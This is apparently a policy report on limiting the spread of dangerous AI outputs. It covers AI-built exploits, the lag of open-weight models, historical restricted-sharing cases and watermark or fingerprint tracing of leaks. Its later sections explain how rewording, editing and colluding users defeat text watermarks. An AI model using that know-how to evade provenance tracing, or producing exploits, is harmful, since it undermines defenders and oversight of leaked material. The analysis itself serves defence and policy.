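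Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Mythos Preview again produced eight full exploits. Each cost about $2,000 to produce and gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

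These results overstate how easy a real attack would be. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the ability is no longer confined to a restricted model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarised a test in which GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received into working one-click exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

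Organisations are meanwhile getting slower at fixing security flaws. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data came partly from over a billion repair records held by the security firm Qualys. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) says that defenders are working harder than ever but still falling behind.

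Secrecy can therefore protect users while developers write a fix, but not for most of the time it takes to install it. Finders often withhold technical details for about 45 days after a fix appears. That made more sense when experts needed weeks to work out the details from the fix. Online services are an exception, because a company that runs its own software can install the fix everywhere before telling anyone. An embargo can also shorten the dangerous period by allowing time to prepare packages and firewall rules, as the PHP group tried to do.

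### When anyone's model can do it

A restricted output loses most of its special value once an unrestricted model can produce the same thing. Open-weight models are the most important to watch, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. Their developers can't withdraw them or check who uses them, and users can often remove their safeguards.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the long attack.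 Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so these figures estimate the length of the head start.

The size of the lag depends on the test. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive tasks rated by how long a human would need, according to The Decoder. The lag is shorter on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it scored 55 on an independent index, and only one closed model scored higher, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

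Benchmark scores can make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. A model with a high general score also isn't necessarily good at writing exploits.

The gap may also be wider for the models that developers restrict. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. If open models followed that trend six or seven months behind, they would take a little over a year, until about the middle of 2027, to match Mythos Preview.

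They seem to have been quicker on at least one task. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Glasswing began, and it scored higher at finding known flaws than two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). By October it had produced the Firefox exploits. In Anthropic's June test, Mythos Preview built eight exploits from Firefox fixes, while the company's best public model built two. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but the exclusive period for this kind of exploit may have lasted only about five months.

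Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access, and it delayed the public release by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is about how long maintainers needed to fix a serious flaw when they got to it promptly, and a third of the median time organisations needed to install a fix.

The leak model's figures cover five years, but open models may catch up sooner. Suppose an exploit would otherwise stay exclusive for six months. At the illustrative rate, 50 holders have only about a 2.5% chance of leaking it in that time, so other people's models are a much bigger threat to the secret than the holders. With 5,000 holders, the chance is 92%. The two threats are about equal at 2,000 holders, but this number could be anywhere from 200 to several hundred thousand across the range of rates in the table.

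So the head start helped, but it was too short for much of the software it was meant to protect. Glasswing's partners and Mozilla fixed flaws that attackers could otherwise have been looking for with the same model. Most of the flaws reported to open-source projects still had no known fix in November, after GLM-5.3 had become available to everyone. A longer restriction on Mythos Preview would have helped those projects only if other AI developers had also delayed releasing comparable models.

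The argument needs different evidence in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so a six-month lag in hacking is weak evidence about virology. There is no fix to wait for in biology, but a delay could still give people time to develop a vaccine or a better way of screening DNA orders. These take far longer than two weeks, and a dangerous laboratory procedure would have to stay secret until they were ready.

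## Has sharing dangerous results only with approved people worked?

Scientists had to decide who should see dangerous results long before AI models produced any. They can publish everything, keep everything secret, or publish a summary and give the details only to approved people. The third option is close to what AI developers do with restricted models, except that the approved person takes away a copy of the result. Scientists have rarely tried it, and the outcomes have varied widely.

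| Case | Material withheld | Who could still get it | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Key details of two experiments | Authors, editors and official reviewers | About three months | The advisory board reversed its advice |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Genetic sequence | Unclear, but probably a few other laboratories | At least until others re-examined the toxin | The danger turned out to be smaller |
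| Protein-design study, 2025 | Sensitive data and code | Researchers approved through a nonprofit | Over a year so far | Still in force |
| Lattice cryptography, November 2026 | The whole result | Several outside cryptographers | 14 days | Planned publication |
| Other cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Methods and names of algorithms | Two AI developers, governments and at least one other company | Ongoing, with hints within days | Still in force |

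No known leak ended any of these restrictions, so they mostly illustrate other ways in which restricted sharing can fail.

### The channel that nobody built

In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that is often deadly in people, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human influenza. The groups, led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

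The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers. Its members thought the main finding was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. They also worried that the details would let someone else make such a virus. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the papers without key details, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. People with a real need for the details, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains, would have to get them another way.

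On 30 March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. After the researchers presented new data, most members now thought the papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. New evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature suggested that health officials could use the findings to judge which wild strains to worry about. Members also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to withhold information that could protect them.

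The six dissenters had heard the same presentations and still thought Fouchier's revised paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus. They also doubted that surveillance systems at the time could make much use of it.

These reasons don't fully explain why the board dropped the idea of approved recipients, because it said in the same document that the need for such a channel had "never been more apparent". It wrote that building one raised complex questions, many of them legal. According to CTV News, the main legal problem was export control. Withholding information for security reasons triggered export control laws, so if the journals had redacted the papers, it would have been impossible to share the missing details. That mattered a great deal for H5N1, because many of the officials who could use the details worked in countries where the virus was endemic.

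One member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to stick to redaction, according to CTV News. It's hard to tell how many votes this affected. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka attributed the decision to a better understanding of the public health benefits. The unanimous vote on his paper suggests that the new data persuaded members. The vote on Fouchier's was closer, and some of the twelve who voted to publish it might well have chosen to share the details only with approved people if there had been a working channel for doing so.

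Even a working channel for restricted sharing would have started late, because the experiments were complete and the manuscripts were with two journals by the time the board saw them. The board wanted scientists and funders to look for such problems early in a project. It also noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. Another capable laboratory could therefore have tried something similar without reading the papers, and it would have known from the publicity that the experiment could succeed.

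### A danger that shrank on inspection

Two years later, scientists at California's Department of Public Health withheld part of a result, with a clearer plan for when the secrecy would end. They had isolated a strain of the botulism bacterium from an infant, who survived, and the strain seemed to make a new type of toxin. Doctors had antitoxins for the seven known types, but each worked against only one type and none worked against the new one, according to Scientific American. The scientists described the discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the genetic sequences.

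The journal planned to add the toxin's sequence once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier, whose own paper had caused the earlier dispute, asked why the scientists hadn't waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. The journal's deputy editor told Branswell that the discovery was important enough that other scientists should know about it. That seems right, because a doctor treating the next patient needs to know that the usual antitoxin may fail, but doesn't need the sequence.

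This restriction was also easier to maintain than one on the H5N1 papers would have been. Nobody could work out the sequence from the published description, and sequencing the bacterium required a sample. An outsider would have had to steal one or wait for another patient with the same strain.

It is less clear who made the decision. The lead researcher, Stephen Arnon, told a newspaper that it followed consultation with the US government, according to Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013). But *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) described a process with no recommendation to withhold the sequence and no conditions on publication. If Korch was speaking for the government, as seems likely, both accounts could be true. The researchers may have asked for advice and then been more cautious than anyone told them to be.

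They had also overestimated the danger. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, already called the new type "purported". CIDRAP reported that researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin later found the toxin to be less of a threat than the first reports suggested.

Withholding a result makes this sort of mistake harder to catch, because fewer people can check how dangerous the result is. The researchers who re-examined the toxin might equally have found that it was more dangerous than its discoverers thought. They presumably needed the bacterium or its sequence, so sharing with a few qualified laboratories probably corrected an error that total secrecy would have preserved. This is a good argument for sharing with approved recipients, but it isn't much evidence that approval keeps results from attackers, since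 we don't know whether any attacker tried to get this one.

### Contracts, tiers and an endowment

A company, a nonprofit and a journal set up the nearest thing to the channel that the board wanted in 2012. Firms that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. In computer tests, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI design tools could alter a toxic protein enough to get past this screening while keeping its structure, and potentially its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported both the weakness and the software patches that greatly improved detection.

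The team kept two kinds of information from the public. One was the weakness in the screening systems. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the project began in late 2023, and the team worked confidentially with partners for ten months on ways to test and repair those systems. The team published in October 2025, after DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. This was much like a software embargo, and no leak before publication is publicly known.

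The data and code behind the study could still help someone look for ways around the improved screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations about them. Some wanted full openness so that people could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

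A researcher who wants the restricted material has to:

- give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use;
- satisfy a committee of biosecurity experts that they are a legitimate scientist doing relevant research;
- sign a usage agreement, which includes non-disclosure terms, before receiving anything.

The agreement goes further than OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum because it restricts what recipients may tell others as well as who may apply. But like any contract, it binds only those who sign it, and Microsoft describes no technical way to control a copy after delivery. The tiers reduce the number of people who have the most dangerous material, since a researcher who needs only a summary never receives the code.

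Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running permanently. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and a trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. The board's 2012 proposal had none of these provisions. It isn't clear whether the same arrangement would comply with export-control law if the material were instructions for altering a virus.

No leak from IBBIS is publicly known either, but that is weak evidence so far. If 20 people had the data and each leaked at the illustrative rate of 0.001 a year, the chance of a leak by December 2026 would be about 2%. At ten times that rate, it would still be only about 21%. A first year without a leak is therefore the most likely outcome in both cases.

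Even perfect secrecy would keep only the finished results from attackers. Wittmann and colleagues used open-source design tools, so a skilled attacker could still attempt the same work from scratch.

### Publishing an attack with a second opinion

Cryptographers normally publish attacks, because people come to trust a system after it survives many attempts to break it. Anthropic followed this practice in July 2026 with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview helped to find, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a deliberately simplified version of the widely used cipher AES.

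On 30 November the company published a result that sounded more alarming. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems underlying lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with very many dimensions. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices to protect data from future quantum computers.

An outside panel explained why this attack didn't break the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the lattices by two numbers: *n*, the size of each structured block, and *k*, the number of blocks. For a fixed *k*, the attack takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps, a number that grows far more slowly with *n* than it does for previous attacks. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and add security by increasing *k*, which makes the attack take many more steps. Even against the smallest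 versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer.

Publishing therefore gave defenders a reason to be more careful without giving attackers anything they could use at the time. The panel expected others to improve the attack, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*, 2026).

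Anthropic had shared the results with several of the panel's members on 16 November. These approved recipients knew about the unpublished attack for two weeks, until their assessment and the papers came out on the same day. The secret was easy to keep because the wait was short and had a planned end. Even so, AI and security researchers speculated for days before publication about a "bombshell" in encryption. They may have heard about the lattice result or the more serious findings that became public two days after it.

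### Withholding an attack but warning about it

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He had learned of it through classified channels and wouldn't name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

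Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

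The choice between publishing and withholding here depended mostly on who would be exposed. A practical attack on cryptography in use could harm people who had no time to replace it, while the lattice attack needed far more computing power than anyone has. The developers don't say how practical the withheld attacks are. But the British official expected the threat to remain a national security matter rather than one criminals could exploit, which suggests that the attacks take considerable resources to use.

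Replacing the vulnerable systems will also take much longer than fixing a typical software flaw. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace an algorithm everywhere they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. By comparison, the PHP embargo had to last ten weeks, and it failed a day before it was due to end.

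In one respect, even 2030 is too soon to reveal the attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA notice warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect messages that have already been recorded, so the attack would have to stay secret for as long as their contents are sensitive.

### What the warning gives away

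The developers could have kept everything secret, but then few organisations would have had a reason to hurry. However, adversaries also learn from a warning that there is a weakness to find in the mathematics rather than in one company's software, and that two teams with advanced AI models found weaknesses separately. They can also rule out the standards that the developers describe as unaffected.

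The announcement can make a search worthwhile that wasn't before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking for such a weakness costs $50 million and that success is worth $1 billion to the funder. If the funder thinks the chance of success is 1%, the search has an expected value of $10 million and won't start. If the announcement raises that estimate to 20%, the expected value rises to $200 million. Large intelligence agencies were probably looking already, so the announcement may change their plans very little. It would matter more to an AI developer abroad that had never tried.

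Official advice adds further clues, because it is hard to tell people what to replace without suggesting what is weak. Tsai quotes an outside cryptography engineer who inferred likely targets from which algorithms the NSA treated as urgent in its guidance. His inference may be wrong, but others with the relevant skills could make the same one.

Some of the clues came from people close to the secret. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's chief executive said publicly that the company "were briefed on something", called it a big deal, and told people which broad kinds of encryption to assume were affected. He then walked this back and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that another well-known security expert wrote that a reliable source had told him which algorithm was involved. If the source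 was right, the identity of the algorithm had leaked within days, although the method had not.

Saying less also has drawbacks. Soghoian argues that people without solid information panic, and that rushing to replace encryption can take important systems down. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement two days later still left people to judge the danger mainly from its reassuring tone. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent.

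Academic cryptographers could give better explanations, but Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief the academics and let them speak publicly. That would help the public judge the danger, but every expert who explains it risks revealing another clue. A panel could perhaps publish an agreed estimate of the resources the attacks require without discussing how they work, as CIRG partly did for lattices, though even that estimate might help an attacker.

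The dispute is also about who gets to approve recipients. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the developers' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. The NSA breaks codes, so it has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses. The best argument for its involvement is that it can protect classified information better than most companies. But the more it restricts outside research, the more everyone else has to trust its account of the danger.

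The developers are strengthening safeguards on both their commercial and internal models so that the models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. For this kind of output, they no longer rely only on choosing careful recipients. They concede that laboratories outside the United States also do research, so neither their safeguards nor the NSA's rules can stop someone elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses.

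### What made a restriction last

Restricted sharing worked best when defenders could use the warning without the dangerous details. A DNA company could install a screening patch without receiving the full set of altered proteins, and a doctor could watch for a new kind of botulism without the toxin's sequence. This was much harder with H5N1, because the mutations health officials wanted to look for were also what a person making a dangerous virus would want to know. Cryptography is in between, because people can replace an algorithm without knowing how to attack it, but they have to know which one to replace.

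A restriction also needs someone to run it and an event that will end it. IBBIS had a committee, contracts and money in place before the study appeared, while the H5N1 board was asking for a way to share the details with approved people after the papers had gone to journals. The restriction on the lattice papers was due to end on their publication date, and the botulinum researchers were waiting for an antitoxin. Withholding the cryptographic weaknesses has no comparable end point, because organisations will finish replacing their encryption at very different times.

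The hardest condition to meet is that outsiders can't easily find the same result themselves. The botulinum sequence came closest to meeting it, because there were few samples to sequence. Anyone with the right tools and skill can search for a redesigned protein or a mathematical attack, and more capable public models will make that search easier.

Five cases are too few to show that these conditions are sufficient. The successful arrangements would also be hard to copy for most AI outputs. IBBIS's committee manages the material from a single study, while Anthropic alone has reported thousands of software flaws. If maintainers had to apply to a committee before reading each report, they would fix fewer flaws.

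## Can a leaked output be traced to the user who received it?

A developer can often trace a long passage of text if nobody has changed the wording. Short answers, code and paraphrased facts are much harder to trace, and much of what access programmes provide takes one of those forms. Tracing can't undo the leak of an exploit. It is useful mainly because it may make people more careful beforehand and can show where a leak began.

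### Searching the logs

The simplest method is for the developer to record what its model writes for each user, without changing the output, and search that record when a leaked text turns up. Model output is partly random, so two users rarely get the same long passage, and an exact match on a few sentences is strong evidence of which user received the text.

American investigators have already asked for something similar. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The administrator of several child abuse websites had mentioned specific ChatGPT prompts and some of the answers to an undercover agent. The government didn't know who he was, so it asked OpenAI to identify the user. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged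 crimes, so even harmless text can be used to identify someone.

Most legal requests start from a known account. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) calls for enough information to identify the account unambiguously, which an exploit with no name on it doesn't provide. But a developer investigating a leak from its own access programme would presumably search its records without waiting for a warrant.

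The search works only while the records exist, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default for Mythos models, a much shorter period than the PHP embargo. A developer could delete the text but keep a hash of each short run of words for longer, which would let it recognise a copied passage without storing a readable copy of everybody's work.

### A different copy for each recipient

The sender can also make every copy slightly different. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a film distributor that hides a distinct code in the scenes of each copy it sends to reviewers before release. If the film leaks, the distributor can use the code to identify the reviewer who received that copy. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, call this fingerprinting and expect the threat of detection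 to deter people from releasing their copies.

The same method works for documents. Someone sending an embargoed notice to 100 companies can make every copy different by choosing between two interchangeable wordings in each of seven places, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible versions.

Giving each recipient a different version of a report can help trace leaks by people whom the developer's logs don't cover. The researcher could send one version to her colleague and another to a supplier, and later find out which version leaked. This would not have helped much with PHP, though, because the forum post gave only details that would have been the same in every copy.

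### A mark in the choice of words

Nobody can write 5,000 versions of every answer by hand, but a language model can vary its wording as it writes. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in those choices that readers don't notice and the developer can test for. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, explain the standard design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

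1. The developer chooses a secret key.
2. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the system combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The system makes green tokens slightly more likely. This rarely matters when only one word fits, but it tips the balance when several would do.
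4. To test a text, the developer uses the key to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens.

If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, unmarked text of *T* tokens should contain about γ*T* green ones. For a text with *G* green tokens, the test computes

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*),

which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage, about 150 words, contains 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100. Then z is about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high.

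A bigger nudge makes the mark easier to detect, but it can also make the writing less natural, as *XMark* (2026) explains. Some newer designs avoid this by randomising the direction of the nudge, so the model's word probabilities stay the same on average. The test needs only the text and the key, so the developer doesn't have to keep anyone's conversations.

### From a mark to a name

The watermark described so far shows only that the text came from the developer's model. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an easy way to identify the user as well, by giving each user a separate key. The developer tests the leaked text with every key and attributes it to the user whose key matches best.

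With 5,000 users, an unmarked text has 5,000 chances to be flagged by accident. If each user's test wrongly flags one unmarked text in a million, the chance that at least one test flags a given unmarked text is about 0.5%. To keep the overall risk at one in a million, each test's false-positive rate must be 5,000 times lower, and a stricter test misses more of the marked texts.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, found that false detections rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. They then used some tokens only to show that a mark exists and the rest to identify the user. This cut the rate with 2,000 keys to 9.5%, which is still far too high to justify suspending an account. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a much stricter test with 100,000 users. The test wrongly flagged only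 one unmarked text in a million and never attributed a marked text to the wrong user, but it identified the source of only half of the marked texts.

Another approach is to write the user's number into the text in binary digits, or bits. A programme with 5,000 users needs 13 bits, because 12 can distinguish only 4,096 users. The system uses the key to assign each token to one of the 13 positions, then favours green tokens where the user's digit is 1 and red tokens where it is 0. The developer recovers each digit by checking whether most of the tokens assigned to that position are green or red.

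A 200-token passage gives only about 15 votes for each of the 13 digits that identify a user, and a single wrong digit gives either another user's ID or one that belongs to nobody. If each digit is right 95% of the time, all 13 are right only about half the time.

Cohen and colleagues encode a user number by combining simpler marks that carry no number themselves. For 13 binary digits, the developer needs 26 keys, one for each possible value of each digit, instead of 5,000. Earlier proofs that a mark would survive editing covered only one response to one prompt, but people normally ask several questions and assemble a text from the answers. Cohen and colleagues proved that their marks also survive in a text assembled this way, as long as it keeps enough of the model's writing.

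Tracing an output to a user can take a lot of text. Their system marks each block of text with one randomly chosen digit of the user's number. A block is a stretch of text unpredictable enough to hold a mark. One block is enough to show that the model wrote the text, but by their formula, it takes about 93 blocks to have a 99% chance of containing all 13 digits.

### What the newest marks achieve

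Later researchers have managed with much less text, although they measure success in tests and don't prove it. Park and colleagues spread every digit over many tokens and add redundant digits so that the decoder can correct some errors. They also give more weight to a digit when its tokens clearly favor one value than when the count is close. These steps matter because the whole number must be correct. With an older method, they read 93% of individual digits correctly but only 21% of complete 32-bit numbers.

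In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) put a little information about every digit into every token. Their design did better than the earlier ones they tested, but none worked well on edited text.

| Test | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 16 bits, unaltered | 200 tokens | Whole number correct in 96.6% of texts |
| Park and colleagues, 16 bits, 10% of words replaced | 200 tokens | Whole number correct in 86.0% |
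| Park and colleagues, 32 bits, unaltered | 200 tokens | Whole number correct in 89.8% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 32 bits, 10% of words changed | 250 to 350 tokens | Whole number almost never correct |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 32 bits, reworded by another model | 250 to 350 tokens | Each digit barely better than a coin toss |

The results after light editing seem to conflict because Gloaguen and colleagues used a number twice as long as Park and colleagues did, and deliberately faint marks that barely affect the writing. A developer that accepts a stronger mark and needs only 13 bits can probably expect results closer to Park and colleagues'. Gloaguen and colleagues still consider robust marking of this kind an open problem.

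They also object that most earlier tests start with text that is known to carry a mark. A decoder produces a number for any text, even an unmarked newspaper article. If it reads 13 random bits, there is a 61% chance that they match one of the 5,000 users. If the programme uses 32-bit numbers instead, the chance is about one in 860,000. Adding spare bits is therefore a simple way to protect people from being accused at random.

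In principle, tracing exact copies needs very little text. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved that the length needed grows with log *N* / *h*, where *N* is the number of users and *h* measures how unpredictable each token is. Their formula and their measurement for the small model Qwen2.5 imply that about ten tokens would be enough to identify one of 5,000 users, with a one-in-a-million risk of implicating anyone innocent. But their method requires an exact match, and nobody has established how much text would be needed if it had been edited.

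*h* was 3.80 for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 2.34 for Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5, the more predictable model, needs about 60% more text for the same certainty. Li and colleagues also simulated a very faint mark with 4,096 users. After 1,400 symbols, they detected the mark 99% of the time but named the right user only 28% of the time. A developer may therefore know that its model wrote a leaked text without knowing which user received it.

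### When users combine their copies

Thirteen bits are enough only if each leaked text comes from one user. If two users with the codes 011 and 101 compare copies, they can see that the first two digits differ, and they can mix passages to produce a copy that reads 001 or 111. Those codes belong to other people, so the leak would be traced to an innocent user instead of the colluders.

Verified users can collude without intending to, for example when three of them mix their codes by pasting their results into a joint report.

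A fingerprinting code is a set of user codes long enough to survive such mixing. It guarantees that the developer can identify at least one colluder if there are at most *c*. The developer may not be able to identify them all, because the group might leak just one member's copy.

In Gábor Tardos's design, each user gets a string of random binary digits, and the probability of a 1 at each position is chosen secretly. The developer scores every user by how closely their string matches the leaked copy. Users who collude by mixing their copies can choose only among the digits their copies contain at each position, so the mixture still resembles at least one of their strings more than it resembles an innocent user's.

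According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the length of Boneh and Shaw's codes grows with *c*⁴ log *n* for *n* users and *c* colluders, and the length of Tardos's with *c*² log *n*. Doubling the number of colluders therefore makes Boneh and Shaw's codes 16 times as long and Tardos's four times as long. Tardos also proved that no code can improve on *c*². Adding users lengthens the codes much less, because the length grows only with the logarithm of their number.

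*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the original length as 100*c*² ln(*n*/ε), where ε is the accepted risk of accusing an innocent user. Later researchers cut this to about 2*c*² ln *n*, but that is a limit for very large groups, and a practical code would be somewhat longer. The table applies both formulas to 5,000 users, with ε set to one in a thousand for the original design. The last column assumes that text can carry the shorter code at the rate Park and colleagues achieved, 32 bits in 200 tokens.

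| Colluders | Tardos's original code | Best later codes | Text for the later codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,200 bits | 70 bits | 430 tokens |
| 3 | 13,900 bits | 150 bits | 960 tokens |
| 5 | 38,600 bits | 430 bits | 2,700 tokens |
| 10 | 154,000 bits | 1,700 bits | 10,600 tokens |

Protecting against two or three colluders looks feasible for a long report. Protecting against ten would take about 8,000 words, and few leaked findings are that long. A film has much more room for a code, which is partly why fingerprinting suits it better.

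### Outputs that can't carry a mark

A watermark can only be embedded where the model could have chosen different words. Cohen and colleagues point out that if a user asks for the text of the Gettysburg Address, a correct answer has only one possible wording, so it can't carry a watermark. A short answer also contains too few choices to distinguish one user from another. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) cautions against testing very short texts.

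Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does because a program has to run. The model can vary names and comments, but it has little choice about the steps that make an exploit work. Researchers are trying to make watermarks in code more robust, for example in *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025). For now, searching the logs seems more promising when somebody leaks an unusual piece of code unchanged.

Rewording weakens a watermark and defeats a search for exact matches. People often reword things for innocent reasons, such as summarising a finding for a manager or translating it for a colleague. A search by meaning might still find the original conversation, but it would also return other users' conversations about the same flaw.

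Some findings don't depend on wording. If a hint from the researcher lets a friend find the flaw with a different model, anything the friend publishes contains that other model's words, so no mark in the original output could be used to trace it to the researcher.

### Blame, deterrence and theft

A trace identifies the account that first received an output, which may not belong to the person who leaked it. If the researcher sends her exploit to a colleague for a good reason and an intruder steals it from the colleague's mailbox, the developer would trace it to her, even though she was a victim. The trace is still useful because her company can look for the break-in and find out what else the intruder took. But it hardly deters the intruder, since the mark identifies someone else.

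Tracing should work better against people who leak on purpose. *Three Bricks* calls its identification rate "dissuasive enough", and even a moderate chance of discovery might deter someone who could lose their career. The developer could suspend the leaker's account or pursue any penalties the contract allows.

Tracing may reduce the total risk only modestly. If 40% of leaks are deliberate and tracing prevents half of those (both numbers are invented), the illustrative leak rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0008 a year. The chance that at least one of 5,000 holders leaks within 90 days then falls from 71% to 63%. The benefit is larger if most leaks are deliberate, but the PHP case gives little reason to think they are.

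Fear of blame could also discourage useful sharing. A researcher who expects to be blamed for anything that happens to her report may send it to fewer maintainers or leave out details they need. She might also hesitate to admit losing a file. Developers could reduce this problem by treating a trace as the start of an inquiry and being lenient with users who report a loss quickly.

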